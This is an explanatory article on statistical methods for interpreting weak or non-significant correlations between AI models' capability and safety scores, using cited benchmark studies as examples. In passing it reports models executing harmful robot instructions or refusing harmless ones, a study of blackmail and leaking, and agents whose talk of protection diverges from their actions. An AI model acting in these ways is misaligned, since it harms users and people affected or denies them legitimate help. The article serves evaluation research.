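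| C | 60, 70, 80 | 88, 80, 72 |

Within every developer, safety falls by 8 points for each 10-point gain in capability, a correlation of −1, but the developers' average capability and safety scores rise together, a correlation of +1. Across all nine models, these trends largely cancel, and r is 0.11. Statisticians use the term Simpson's paradox for a trend that disappears or reverses within subgroups. Researchers can check for it by subtracting each developer's averages from its models' scores and correlating what is left, then correlating the averages.

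*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) reports a case of this kind. The study gave models harmful instructions for a simulated hospital robot and harmless versions of the same instructions. Across all 72 models, the rate of carrying out harmful instructions had almost no correlation with the rate of refusing harmless ones (−0.10). But the correlation was −0.89 among the seven Claude models and −0.82 among the seven Gemini models, which suggests that these developers' more cautious models also refused more harmless instructions.

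These results are tentative because Nakao and Takemoto looked within these two families after noticing patterns in them. An exact test for the Claude models gives a p-value of 0.012, which would not be significant after correcting for looking at seven families.

### Release date and safety training

Newer models tend to be more capable, and they have often had more safety training. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) found that release date accounts for about half the variance in the main capability factor across 96 model configurations, a correlation of 0.71. Among the models Nakao and Takemoto tested, newer ones carried out fewer harmful instructions, with a correlation of −0.61 between release date and violations. Purely as an illustration, these figures together would imply a correlation of 0.71 × 0.61 = 0.43 between capability and safety even if neither affected the other.

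The same mechanism can hide a relation. The correlation among models of the same date (the partial correlation) is

(r_xy − r_xd × r_yd) / √[(1 − r_xd²)(1 − r_yd²)]

where x is capability, y is safety and d is date. If r_xy is 0.11 and the other two correlations are 0.71 and 0.61, the result is −0.58. Among models released at the same time, the more capable ones would be clearly less safe, and general progress in safety training would have covered this up.

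To adjust for release date, one regresses each score on it and correlates the residuals. Zhu warns that release date also reflects real advances in later models. Adjusting for it therefore changes the question from whether more capable models are safer to whether they are safer than other models released around the same time. A straight-line adjustment can also fit badly. Nakao and Takemoto, for example, found no steady improvement over time in the Gemini and Qwen families.

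The amount of safety training would be a better variable to adjust for, but developers seldom publish it, and date is a crude substitute. According to *Misstatements, misperceptions, and mistakes in controlling for covariates in observational research*, adjusting for a badly measured variable can leave the bias in place or increase it. Someone who only wants to know whether the more capable models on the market are also safer doesn't need to adjust for anything.

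### The limits of these explanations

Suppose the team in the running example corrects its correlation of 0.11 for noise, which raises it to 0.16, and then for a panel with half the normal spread in capability, which raises it to 0.31. The interval now runs from −0.63 to 0.87, and the p-value is still 0.56, because neither correction adds information about whether the relation exists.

The corrections can also overestimate the correlation. A narrow panel lowers the measured reliability as well as the correlation, so correcting for both narrow range and low reliability can count the same problem twice. *Meta-Analysis of Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* describes this risk for job ratings. Research on hiring tests relied on range corrections for decades. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) re-examined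 those corrections and concluded that the tests' relations with job performance were "considerably lower than previously thought".

A team can also nearly always find an explanation for a weak correlation. Given the same correlation of 0.11, a team that hoped for a positive one can blame noise or a ceiling effect, and a team that hoped for a negative one can blame release dates. Such an explanation is useful because the team can test it. If a ceiling effect is hiding the relation, harder questions should raise the correlation, and the team can write that prediction down before running them. Until the team has the new scores, the explanation gives it a reason to measure again but no more support for its hypothesis.

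## When is a non-significant result evidence of no relation?

A non-significant result is evidence of no relation only if the data count against every correlation strong enough to matter. The correlation of 0.11 across 30 models counts against a true correlation of 0.5, but it can't exclude one of 0.3. Researchers can check this with an equivalence test or a Bayes factor. For either, they need only r, n and one choice, which they should make before seeing the data.

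### Absence of evidence

In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, Altman and Bland (1995) objected to the medical habit of calling a trial "negative" when its result was not significant. The word implies that the trial showed there was no difference, when usually it only failed to show one. In one of their examples, a trial compared the drug octreotide with sclerotherapy, an injection treatment, for bleeding from swollen veins. A calculation had suggested that 1,800 patients were needed, but the trial included only 100. Even if the treatments had differed by as much as the researchers thought worthwhile, the trial had a 5% chance of a significant result. The researchers concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although the 95% confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points. It is the same kind of mistake to call capability "decoupled"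 from misbehaviour because a test of 12 models found no significant correlation.

Treating a non-significant result as evidence of no effect can hide a real effect for years. Of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack, only five found a significant effect, but all 24 together showed that the drugs cut deaths by 22%. Altman and Bland write that doctors took a long time to appreciate the value of streptokinase, the drug used in most of the trials, because of the non-significant results. Halsey (2025) writes in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence* that around half of scientific papers still wrongly report non-significant results as showing no effect.

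Eliezer Yudkowsky's forum post *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (2007) disputes the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". If an observation would make a hypothesis more probable, then failing to make that observation must make the hypothesis less probable. For example, a lack of sabotage in wartime is at least some evidence that there is no group of saboteurs.

Yudkowsky is right that a non-significant result is evidence of no relation, but the strength of that evidence depends on the study's power. If ρ is zero, 95% of studies of 30 models get a non-significant result. If ρ is 0.11, about 91% do, so a non-significant result favours zero over 0.11 by only 0.95/0.91, or 1.04 to 1, which is almost no evidence against a weak correlation. If ρ is 0.50, only 19% do, so the same result favours zero over 0.50 by about 5 to 1, which is fair evidence against a strong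 correlation.

### Equivalence tests

An ordinary test assumes that ρ is zero and checks whether the data contradict that. An equivalence test assumes that ρ is strong enough to matter and checks whether the data contradict that instead. The usual version is the two one-sided tests procedure, or TOST. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, gives the steps for a correlation:

1. Choose the smallest correlation of interest, b, before seeing the data. The bounds are then −b and +b.
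2. Test whether ρ could be +b or higher, using Z = [artanh(r) − artanh(b)] × √(n − 3).
3. Test whether ρ could be −b or lower, using Z = [artanh(r) + artanh(b)] × √(n − 3).
4. If both one-sided p-values are below 0.05, conclude that ρ lies between −b and +b. The larger of the two is the p-value for the whole test.

In the running example with bounds of ±0.3, the first test gives Z = (0.110 − 0.310) × √27 = −1.03 (p = 0.15). The second gives Z = 2.18 (p = 0.015). The data rule out a correlation of −0.3 or lower but not one of +0.3 or higher, so the equivalence test fails. With bounds of ±0.5, the larger p-value is 0.011 and the test passes.

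A quicker way to get the same answer is to check whether the 90% confidence interval lies inside the bounds. A one-sided test at the 0.05 level rejects a bound that is more than 1.645 standard errors from the estimate, and the 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors either way, so this check passes exactly when both tests do. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, call the interval and the test "a single decision expressed two ways". The interval is 90% and not 95% because each bound is tested separately at the 5% level. The true correlation can't be beyond both bounds at once, so the risk of wrongly declaring equivalence is still at most 5%.

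For a correlation of 0.11 across 30 models, the 90% interval runs from −0.20 to 0.403. It fits inside ±0.5 but not inside ±0.3. It also extends slightly past ±0.40, the limit *Safetywashing* uses for a low correlation (p = 0.052).

These calculations assume independent models. If the 30 models come from six developers and carry about as much information as 14 independent ones, as in the earlier example, the 90% interval widens to [−0.38, 0.55], so the test fails at ±0.5 as well.

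A correlation can also be significantly different from zero yet equivalent to zero for practical purposes. If r were 0.11 across 1,000 independent models, the 90% interval would run from 0.06 to 0.16, which excludes both zero and any correlation of 0.2 or more.

*IatroBench* is one of the few AI studies to run an equivalence test on a correlation across models. Across five models, the correlation between safety training and the gap in medical information was 0.10, which was far from significant. The study then tested whether the correlation was equivalent to zero within ±0.30, and found a p-value of 0.38 and a 90% interval from −0.79 to 0.85. It correctly concluded that the data could establish neither the predicted relation nor its absence. With five models, even a sample correlation of zero would have an interval of about ±0.82, so the test could not have shown equivalence.

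Results that look similar can still fail an equivalence test. IatroBench also tested whether models omit critical medical actions more often when those actions conflict with safety training. The models covered 72.1% of the actions that conflict and 69.8% of those that don't, a non-significant difference (p = 0.20). An equivalence test on the 16 scenarios with detailed scores did not show that the two rates were equivalent (p = 0.23). The 90% interval for the difference ran from −9.8 to 7.8 percentage points, so a difference of several points in either direction remained possible.

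### How many models an equivalence test needs

Showing that a correlation is weak takes at least as many models as detecting one of the size that would matter. If ρ is really zero, the number needed for 80% power is

n = [(1.645 + 1.282) / artanh(b)]² + 3

The 1.645 comes from the one-sided tests. The 1.282 comes from allowing a 20% total risk of failure. The estimate can stray too far in either direction, so each side may have a 10% risk, and 10% of a bell curve lies beyond 1.282 standard errors on one side.

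With bounds of ±0.2, artanh(b) is 0.203, so the required sample size n is about 212. *Improved procedures and computer programs for equivalence assessment of correlation coefficients* (Shieh, 2021) gives 208 or 212, depending on the approximation.

| Bounds | Models for 80% power if ρ = 0 | Models for 80% power if ρ = 0.10 | Smallest panel that can pass at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.1 | 854 | none is large enough | 272 |
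| ±0.2 | 212 | 593 | 69 |
| ±0.3 | 93 | 145 | 32 |
| ±0.4 | 51 | 64 | 19 |
| ±0.5 | 32 | 36 | 12 |

The third column is usually more realistic, because few correlations are exactly zero. The test has to distinguish the true value from the nearer bound, and the required number of models grows without limit as the distance between them shrinks. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about testing whether a compressed model is as accurate as the original. A team that plans for a true value of zero will often test too few models.

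The last column shows the flaw Shieh finds in the test. With 30 models, even r = 0 has a 90% interval of about ±0.31, so no result can pass at ±0.3. The test is meant to let studies pass wrongly up to 5% of the time, but here no study can pass at all. Shieh proposes a test that uses the full 5%, by setting the passing range for r so that exactly 5% of studies pass when ρ equals the bound. For 30 models and bounds of ±0.3, that range is about −0.04 to 0.04, so r = 0.11 would still fail.

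The new test has the correct error rate and agrees with the old one in large samples, but a pass means very little in a small sample. In Shieh's simulations with 25 observations and bounds of ±0.1, the test passed about 5.3% of the time when ρ was zero. It passes 5% of the time when ρ is 0.1, so a pass hardly distinguishes the two. The 90% interval around an observed correlation of zero would run from −0.34 to 0.34. For small panels of AI models, the older test cannot pass, which better reflects how little the data can show.

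### Choosing the smallest correlation of interest

Researchers need to justify the smallest correlation of interest on grounds that don't depend on the result. Tomek and colleagues suggest asking what result would change practice, how large an effect a theory requires, and whether the field already has a standard. AI safety has no standard like the one drug regulators use, which counts a generic drug as equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of its absorption to the original drug's lies between 0.80 and 1.25.

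The bound can come from a decision. For example, the team in the section on panel size would drop a safety benchmark if its correlation with capability reached 0.40. A strongly negative correlation wouldn't change that decision, so the team only needs to test against +0.40, and a panel can pass this test even if ρ might be very negative.

It may be easier to think in terms of pairs of models. Suppose a company would use capability as a rough guide to safety only if the more capable of two models was also the safer one at least 60% of the time. Turning around the formula for pairs from the first section gives the corresponding correlation:

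b = sin[π × (0.60 − 0.50)] = 0.31

Researchers can also use a theory to set the bound. Tomek and colleagues imagine a drug that halves a muscle's force, perhaps by making the muscle more acidic. If prior work shows that halving the force this way would take a change of about 0.3 pH units, researchers could set bounds of ±0.1. A change inside those bounds would count against acidity as the explanation. Similarly, the illustrative figures for release date in the previous section implied a correlation of 0.43 between capability and safety even if neither affected the other. In the running example, a test rejects a correlation of 0.43 or more (one-sided p = 0.035), so either release date has less influence than those figures suggest, or something else offsets its influence.

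For a replication, Lakens describes testing against the effect that the original study had a 33% chance of detecting, since the original could not reliably detect anything smaller. Wang and colleagues first found a correlation of −0.45 between capability and avoiding blackmail and leaks in 21 models. With that sample, they had a 33% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.35 in size. The 19 models they added later gave a correlation of +0.07, which is enough to reject −0.35 with a one-sided p-value of about 0.04. This is some evidence against the original finding, though the test treats the 19 models as independent.

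If researchers have no decision or theory to base the bound on, Lakens suggests setting it at the smallest effect that their resources let them study reliably. With 30 models and 80% power, that gives a bound of about ±0.51. The running example passes an equivalence test with this bound, but the result is of little use because it doesn't rule out correlations that most safety researchers would care about. Lakens accepts this and argues that very wide bounds at least make a study's limits obvious.

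Conventional effect-size labels are a last resort for choosing the smallest correlation that matters. IatroBench chose ±0.30 as the smallest correlation conventionally considered meaningful, but in the benchmarks Lakens lists, 0.3 is medium and 0.1 is small.

Whatever the reason for the bound, it helps to report results for other bounds too, to show how much the conclusion depends on it. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) tested whether eight top-scoring models were equivalent on a measure of fidelity. It used a bound of 5 percentage points because the next group of models was 30 to 48 points behind, and also reported results for bounds of 3 and 7 points.

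Researchers who didn't choose a bound in advance can still report the narrowest bounds for which their data would pass an equivalence test. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), a study of AI models as graders, calls these "exclusion bounds" and does not present them as proof of equivalence. One of its replications could exclude only effects of at least 0.427 standard deviations, and the paper treats such a result as inconclusive. For the running example, the exclusion bound is just over 0.40.

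### Bayes factors

A Bayes factor compares how probable the observed data are under two hypotheses. The first is usually that the correlation ρ is zero. The second is that there is a relation, and it requires a prior distribution, or prior, which describes how plausible each value of ρ was before the data came in.

Fisher's approximation makes the calculation fairly simple. Apart from a constant that cancels out, the probability of the data for a given ρ (its likelihood) is

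L(ρ) = exp{−(n − 3) × [artanh(r) − artanh(ρ)]² / 2}

For r = 0.11 and n = 30, L is 0.848 at ρ = 0, 0.586 at ρ = 0.3 and 0.074 at ρ = 0.5. Dividing one value of L by another gives a likelihood ratio, which compares two exact values of ρ. The data favour ρ = 0 over ρ = 0.3 by 1.4 to 1 (0.848/0.586), and over ρ = 0.5 by 11 to 1 (0.848/0.074).

Usually the hypothesis of a relation doesn't predict one exact value, so the Bayes factor uses the average of L over the prior. The most common choice is a uniform prior from −1 to 1, which treats every correlation as equally plausible in advance. The average of L over that prior is 0.230, so the data favour zero by 0.848/0.230, or about 3.7 to 1.

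| Hypothesis compared with ρ = 0 | How strongly the data favour zero |
|---|---|
| ρ anywhere from −1 to 1 | 3.7 to 1 |
| ρ anywhere from 0 to 1 | 2.6 to 1 |
| ρ anywhere within ±0.5 | 1.9 to 1 |
| ρ anywhere within ±0.3 | 1.3 to 1 |
| ρ exactly 0.5 | 11 to 1 |
| ρ exactly 0.3 | 1.4 to 1 |
| ρ exactly 0.11 | 0.85 to 1 |

In the last row, the data are about 1.2 times (1/0.85) as likely under a correlation of 0.11 as under a correlation of zero. That value of ρ fits the data best, so no prior could make them support a relation more strongly.

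Halsey cites two common scales. On the first, a Bayes factor of 3 counts as moderate evidence and 10 as strong. The second, a stricter scale for likelihood ratios, requires 8 for moderately strong evidence and 32 for strong. On the first scale, a Bayes factor of 3.7 is moderate evidence that the correlation is zero. If the 30 models provide only as much information as 14 independent ones, the Bayes factor drops to about 2.7, below the threshold for moderate evidence.

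A Bayes factor shows how much the data should change a reader's initial odds, not how probable the hypothesis is. A reader who initially considered zero correlation and the uniform alternative equally likely would end up giving zero a probability of about 79%. A reader who initially considered a relation nine times as likely as none would give zero only about 29%.

Unlike a p-value, a Bayes factor can separate uninformative results from results that support a correlation of zero. Wagenmakers, Verhagen and Ly (2015), in *How to quantify the evidence for the absence of a correlation*, applied it to a claim that lonely people take warmer baths and showers. The original studies had found correlations of 0.57 and 0.37, but nine replications, with more than 3,000 participants in total, found correlations between −0.13 and 0.13. In two replications with non-significant correlations, the data favoured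 zero by 17 to 1 (480 participants, r = −0.01) and by only 2 to 1 (210 participants, r = 0.13). A third replication, with 494 participants, was statistically significant (p = 0.03), yet its Bayes factor slightly favoured zero, by 1.7 to 1.

*Bayesian reanalysis of null results reported in medicine* re-examined 43 null results from a leading medical journal. The evidence for no effect was strong on average but varied widely between studies, and larger samples generally gave stronger evidence.

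With 30 models and the uniform prior, this method can't give strong evidence that the correlation is zero. Even if r were exactly zero, the Bayes factor would be about 4.3, and it would take about 160 models to reach 10.

### How the prior affects the result

The obvious objection to Bayes factors is that researchers can change the result by changing the prior. Wetzels and Wagenmakers (2012), in *A default Bayesian hypothesis test for correlations and partial correlations*, illustrate this with data in which people with more Facebook friends had more grey matter in one part of the brain (r = 0.48, p < 0.002). With one kind of prior, making the alternative hypothesis vaguer could produce arbitrarily strong support for zero correlation, despite the clear correlation in the data. A very vague prior puts most of its weight on very large effects. A moderate effect is then so improbable under the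 alternative that the Bayes factor favours zero.

A correlation can't go beyond −1 or 1, which limits the problem for a uniform prior on ρ. In *A tutorial on Bayesian hypothesis testing of correlation coefficients*, Mulder, Pfadt and Wagenmakers (2025) describe a software module that uses this prior by default. They prefer it to the prior that Wetzels and Wagenmakers had recommended, because the older one puts unrealistically high weight on correlations near −1 and 1.

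Whether a uniform prior is realistic depends on the subject. In psychology, the average correlation is only about 0.21 in size, according to a review that Shieh cites, so a prior that puts half its weight on correlations larger than 0.5 in size seems to give strong relations too much weight. Correlations between safety benchmarks and capability vary much more, from below −0.8 to above 0.8 in *Safetywashing*, so a uniform prior is a reasonable starting point for a benchmark that nobody has tested. It is less reasonable for a benchmark similar to ones that already showed weak correlations.

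Wagenmakers and colleagues recommend a sensitivity analysis, in which researchers calculate the Bayes factor for a range of plausible priors. If the priors lead to materially different conclusions, researchers should acknowledge that the data are ambiguous. In the running example, the Bayes factor favours zero under every spread-out prior in the table, but it ranges from 1.3 (negligible evidence) to 3.7 (moderate evidence). Reporting only the 3.7 would be misleading because the strength of the evidence depends on the prior.

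### Why the Bayes factor and the interval seem to disagree

A Bayes factor of 3.7 in favor of zero correlation can be consistent with a 95% confidence interval from the same data that reaches 0.45. The Bayes factor compares how probable the data are under zero correlation with how probable they are under the alternative hypothesis, while the interval contains the correlations that a test at the 5% level would not reject.

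To build the confidence interval, we test each value of ρ separately and keep it unless the data clearly contradict it. The interval includes 0.45 because, if that were the true correlation, slightly more than 2.5% of studies of this size would find an r of 0.11 or lower. The Bayes factor instead compares how probable the data are if ρ is zero with how probable they are on average over the whole prior.

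The uniform prior puts half its weight on correlations stronger than 0.5 in either direction. The data fit those values so badly that they contribute only about 1% of the average likelihood, so including them nearly halves the average likelihood under the hypothesis of a relation. Leaving them out, with a uniform prior within ±0.5, reduces the Bayes factor from 3.7 to 1.9. Much of the "moderate" evidence for zero is therefore evidence against very strong correlations, which the confidence interval also excludes.

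The Bayes factor of 3.7 is not evidence against a weak correlation such as 0.2. The data fit 0.2 slightly better than zero, by about 1.05 to 1, because the observed correlation of 0.11 is closer to 0.2 than to zero on Fisher's scale.

The same contrast appears if one uses Bayesian methods to assess whether ρ lies within the equivalence bounds. Under a uniform prior, which gives zero no special status, the probability that ρ lies within ±0.3 is 30% before the data and about 85% after. This gives a Bayes factor of about 14 in favour of a correlation weaker than 0.3, which sounds like strong evidence, but the equivalence test with bounds of ±0.3 does not establish equivalence. The Bayes factor is large because the data raised the probability so far above 30%. The equivalence test depends only on whether a correlation of 0.3 is still plausible given the data, and a 15% probability remains outside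 the bounds.

### The case for each method

Lakens argues for equivalence tests mainly because they control errors. Researchers who follow the procedure will wrongly declare a correlation too weak to matter at most 5% of the time in the long run, and they don't have to agree on a prior. They can also calculate in advance how many models they need. To choose a bound, they must decide what size of effect their theory predicts. Otherwise, someone can always answer a non-significant result by claiming that the true effect is smaller than the study could detect, so no result could count against the theory.

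Wagenmakers and colleagues reply that such a test yields a decision but doesn't measure how much the data favour one hypothesis over another. They also argue that high power doesn't make a non-significant result evidence of no relation, because power is an average over all the results a study might have had. In their example, one urn holds nine green balls and one blue, and another holds nine green and one orange. Someone who draws 22 balls from the second urn, replacing each one, has a 90% chance of seeing the orange ball at least once. But if all 22 are green, the draws provide no information about which urn they came from, because that result is equally probable with either urn.

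Another advantage they claim is that researchers can update a Bayes factor whenever new data arrive and stop when the evidence is clear, whereas repeated significance tests need a correction. This would be useful in AI research, where companies release new models all the time, so panels of models tend to grow in stages.

The method can also use an earlier study's result as the prior. For the correlation that weakened in the work of Wang and colleagues, the hypothesis of a relation could be that ρ is about −0.45, with the uncertainty of an estimate from 21 models. The data from the 19 newer models are then roughly 5 times as likely if the correlation is zero as they are under that hypothesis, again treating the models as independent. This comparison is more useful than one with a uniform prior because it tests the relation that the researchers thought they had found.

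For most claims about AI models, though, the equivalence test is closer to what people want to know. A claim that capability and safety are "unrelated" usually means that the correlation is too weak to affect any decision, not that ρ is exactly zero, and a Bayes factor for zero doesn't test that directly. Wagenmakers and colleagues point out that replacing zero with a narrow range, such as ±0.01, gives almost the same Bayes factor. That answers the objection that no correlation is exactly zero, but most teams would also ignore correlations much stronger than 0.01.

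Readers can also compare the 90% interval with bounds of their own. A reader who cares about correlations of 0.2 can see that an interval of −0.20 to 0.40 doesn't exclude them, whatever bound the researchers chose. Tomek and colleagues add that lower p-values from an equivalence test can be treated as gradually stronger support for equivalence, instead of being used only to give a yes-or-no answer. This answers part of the Bayesian objection.

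### Poor measurement produces evidence of no relation

Bad measurement makes both methods more likely to favor no relation, because noisy scores weaken a correlation, and the closer a correlation is to zero, the more easily it passes an equivalence test and the more it raises the Bayes factor for zero. With enough models, even the coin-tossing benchmark from the first section would easily pass an equivalence test.

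Lakens describes an inherent asymmetry between showing an effect and showing that no worthwhile effect exists. Carelessness usually makes a real effect harder to find, so finding one anyway is some evidence that the researcher was competent. A researcher who reports no relation still has to show that the study could have detected one.

A team can allow for noise by narrowing the bounds. Suppose the reliabilities are 0.8 for capability and 0.6 for safety, as in the previous section, and the team wants to show that the correlation between noise-free scores is weaker than 0.2. Noise would shrink a correlation of 0.2 to 0.2 × √(0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 0.14, so the bounds for the measured correlation should be ±0.14. If ρ is zero, the number of models needed for 80% power then rises from 212 to about 440.

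## When should a hypothesis be called supported, rejected or inconclusive?

A directional hypothesis, such as "more capable models are safer", can be called supported if the whole confidence interval lies above the smallest correlation of interest, and rejected if the whole interval lies below it. If the interval contains both zero and that smallest correlation, the result is inconclusive. If the smallest correlation of interest is 0.3, the correlation of 0.11 across 30 models is inconclusive, because its interval, from −0.26 to 0.45, contains both 0 and 0.3.

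### The research hypothesis and the null hypothesis

The research hypothesis is the claim the team cares about, here that capability and safety rise together (ρ is positive). The null hypothesis is usually that ρ is zero. Rejecting the null hypothesis often supports the research hypothesis, so "the data reject the hypothesis" can mean opposite things depending on which hypothesis the writer means.

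The two hypotheses also don't cover every possibility, because ρ could be negative. If the correlation across 30 models were −0.50, the p-value would be about 0.005 and the confidence interval would run from −0.73 to −0.17. Those data would count against both hypotheses. The test doesn't reject either hypothesis when the correlation is 0.11.

Equivalence tests add to the confusion because a significant result in one counts against the research hypothesis. A report is clearest when it describes tests as significant or not significant and uses "supported", "rejected" and "inconclusive" only for the research hypothesis.

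### What "accept" originally meant

The word "accept", which many textbooks tell students never to apply to a null hypothesis, comes from the founders of the theory. In *On the Problem of the Most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, Neyman and Pearson (1933) doubted that probability theory alone could provide valuable evidence that a particular hypothesis was true or false. They looked instead for "rules to govern our behaviour". Such a rule names a quantity to calculate from the data and a cutoff. If the quantity is above the cutoff, one rejects the hypothesis, and otherwise one accepts it. Someone who follows the rule might reject true hypotheses no more than, say, once in a hundred times.

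For Neyman, accepting a hypothesis meant acting as if it were true, under a rule with known error rates, rather than believing it. He used similar wording in applied work. *Neyman distinguishing tests of statistical hypotheses and tests of significance* (2015) quotes a study of home ownership in which the researchers "decided to act on the assumption" that high scores on two measures indicated better chances of buying a home.

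Neyman and Pearson also allowed a third outcome, "remaining in doubt". They left the investigator to decide how to balance the two kinds of error. They compared this decision to a court's, where the relative harm of convicting an innocent person and acquitting a guilty one depends on the consequences.

Ronald Fisher, who had made the 5% level popular, resisted this approach for decades. *Milk, Tea, and Statistics* quotes his view that the null hypothesis is "never proved or established, but is possibly disproved". In *Statistical Methods and Scientific Induction* (1955), Fisher blamed misunderstandings for the idea that significance tests were an "acceptance procedure" leading to decisions. He thought scientists use tests to learn about their material and weigh each case on its merits, instead of applying one fixed level year after year.

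Lehmann concludes in *The Fisher, Neyman-Pearson Theories of Testing Hypotheses* (1993) that the two approaches complement each other in practice despite their philosophical differences. Pearson later admitted that "acceptance" and "rejection" were perhaps unfortunate words.

Fisher argued that nobody can calculate the risk of wrongly accepting the null hypothesis, because that risk depends on how far the true value is from the null. He was right if the true value could be anything. But Neyman (1957) pointed out that how much the error matters also depends on that distance. In a small study, a team that only cares about correlations of 0.3 or more can calculate how often it would miss one of 0.3.

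### A decision rule

*Making 'null effects' informative* (Harms and Lakens, 2018) uses equivalence tests to distinguish effects too small to matter from inconclusive results. The same idea gives a rule for a directional hypothesis, based on comparing the correlation's 95% interval with zero and with b, the smallest correlation of interest.

| Position of the 95% interval | Verdict on "more capable models are safer" |
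|---|---|
| Entirely above b | Supported: positive and large enough to matter |
| Entirely above zero, but contains b | Positive, but possibly trivial |
| Entirely below b | Rejected: too small to matter, or in the wrong direction |
| Contains both zero and b | Inconclusive |

When b is 0.3, an interval from 0.05 to 0.20 falls in the third row. The correlation is probably real, but the hypothesis that it is large enough to matter fails.

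Here are four invented results, all with b = 0.3 and independent models:

| r | Models | 95% interval | p-value for ρ = 0 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 30 | 0.38 to 0.82 | 0.0001 | Supported |
| 0.40 | 30 | 0.05 to 0.66 | 0.03 | Positive, but possibly trivial |
| 0.05 | 200 | −0.09 to 0.19 | 0.48 | Rejected |
| 0.11 | 30 | −0.26 to 0.45 | 0.56 | Inconclusive |

The p-values separate the top two results from the bottom two, but not the third from the fourth. A 90% interval, which equivalence tests use, gives the same four verdicts.

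This rule has known error rates of the kind Neyman and Pearson wanted. If ρ is 0.3 or less, a study will wrongly support the hypothesis at most about 2.5% of the time. If ρ is 0.3 or more, a study will wrongly reject it at most about 2.5% of the time. The price is that small studies often settle nothing. With 30 models and b = 0.3, the verdict depends on r as follows:

- 0.60 or more: supported
- from 0.36 to 0.60: positive, but possibly trivial
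- from −0.07 to 0.36: inconclusive
- below −0.07: rejected

If ρ were zero, about 61% of such studies would be inconclusive and 36% would reject the hypothesis. If ρ were 0.5, only 24% would support it, and another 58% would find a positive but possibly trivial correlation. With at least 164 models, the interval is too narrow to contain both zero and 0.3, so the result can't be inconclusive.

The interval also has to account for some models being related. If the 30 models carry only as much information as 14 independent ones, as in the earlier example with six developers, the interval around 0.65 widens to between 0.17 and 0.88, and the verdict changes from "supported" to "positive, but possibly trivial". The interval around 0.40 widens to between −0.18 and 0.77, which is inconclusive.

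### What to fix beforehand

A team that has seen its data can often get the verdict it wants by adjusting the rule. Preregistration, which means filing a dated plan with an outside registry before collecting the data, makes such adjustments visible. For a correlation study, the plan needs at least five items:

- **Direction.** The team states whether it expects a positive or a negative correlation.
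- **Bound.** If the team in the running example chose b = 0.5 after seeing its interval, which ends at 0.45, it could announce that it had rejected the hypothesis.
- **Panel.** The plan lists the models, or gives a rule for choosing them, such as every model above a certain size that a named set of developers released before a given date.
- **Exclusions.** The plan gives the grounds for dropping a model, such as a failed test run.
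- **Stopping rule.** The plan says when data collection ends.

The stopping rule is especially important when a panel grows in stages. Suppose a team tests its correlation after 10, 20 and 30 models and stops as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05. Each test has a 5% false positive rate, but the team has three chances at a false positive, so the overall rate is about 11%. To keep the overall rate at 5%, the team can test once at a panel size chosen in advance, or plan all three tests and use a stricter threshold of about 0.022 for each.

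Sion (2026) made a thorough plan of this kind for *Before the Choice*, which tested whether a language model internally represents an option it is about to turn down. Sion fixed the main analysis, the exclusions and the minimum sample, then sealed the final test data and opened them only once. The plan also required the model to be competent at the task before the main study could begin. The first candidate got 56% of the easier decisions right, below the required 70%, so Sion dropped it and screened others.

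### Testing several hypotheses

If a team runs 20 independent tests at the 0.05 level and all 20 null hypotheses are true, it has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting at least one significant result. A study that correlates 20 safety scores with capability across one panel of models faces a similar kind of risk, although the 64% figure doesn't apply exactly because tests on the same models aren't independent.

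The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Holm's correction also keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%, however the tests depend on one another, and it detects more real relations. Suppose a team with 30 models tests whether capability correlates with honesty (p = 0.012), refusal of harmful requests (p = 0.030) and resistance to jailbreaks (p = 0.040). All three p-values are below 0.05. Holm's method takes them from smallest to largest:

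1. Compare 0.012 with 0.05/3 = 0.0167. It is smaller, so the correlation with honesty is significant.
2. Compare 0.030 with 0.05/2 = 0.025. It is larger, so the correlation with refusal is not significant.
3. Stop. The correlation with resistance to jailbreaks is not significant either, although 0.040 is below 0.05.

If the second p-value had been 0.020, it would have passed the method's threshold of 0.025 but failed Bonferroni's threshold of 0.0167. The method would then have compared the third p-value, 0.040, with the full 0.05, and all three results would have been significant.

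With 30 models, these p-values correspond to nearly equal correlations of about 0.45, 0.40 and 0.38. To apply the interval rule to three hypotheses, a team can widen each confidence interval from 95% to 98.3%. The interval around 0.40 then includes zero as well as 0.3, so that result becomes inconclusive.

No correction is needed when a claim requires every test to succeed, because each extra test makes the claim harder to establish. Sion's main hypothesis, for example, required the method under study to beat all four competitors.

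### "Supported" and "not supported"

Fukui (2026), in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, gives each prediction a verdict, but some of these verdicts are stronger than the data can support. The study put groups of ten AI agents in a simulated residential facility where an authority figure became increasingly coercive. Fukui varied how many of the agents had a safety instruction in their prompts and ran the simulation in 16 languages. Fukui then calculated a "dissociation" index from keyword counts, meant to capture agents that talk about protecting others without changing what they do.

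Fukui predicted that as the share of safety-instructed agents increased, dissociation would rise more steeply in languages from countries with high "power distance", where people more readily accept unequal power. The registered criterion for support was a correlation above 0.3. Across the 16 languages, the correlation was 0.474, with an interval from −0.028 to 0.785 and a p-value of 0.064. Fukui acknowledged that the result missed the conventional significance threshold but called the prediction "supported by criterion".

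The criterion applies to the sample correlation, not to the interval. With 16 languages and no relation, a sample correlation would exceed 0.3 about 13% of the time. By the rule above, with b = 0.3, the result is inconclusive. It also isn't an independent confirmation, because Fukui registered the criterion after the first stage had shown a correlation of 0.563 in the same 16 languages, and the main analysis pooled the runs from both stages.

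The paper also uses "supported" for results with very different strengths of evidence. It applies the word both to the prediction that dissociation rises with the share of safety-instructed agents, which had a p-value below 0.0001, and to the prediction with a p-value of 0.064. The weaker result appears under the unqualified heading "Power Distance Predicts Dissociation Depth".

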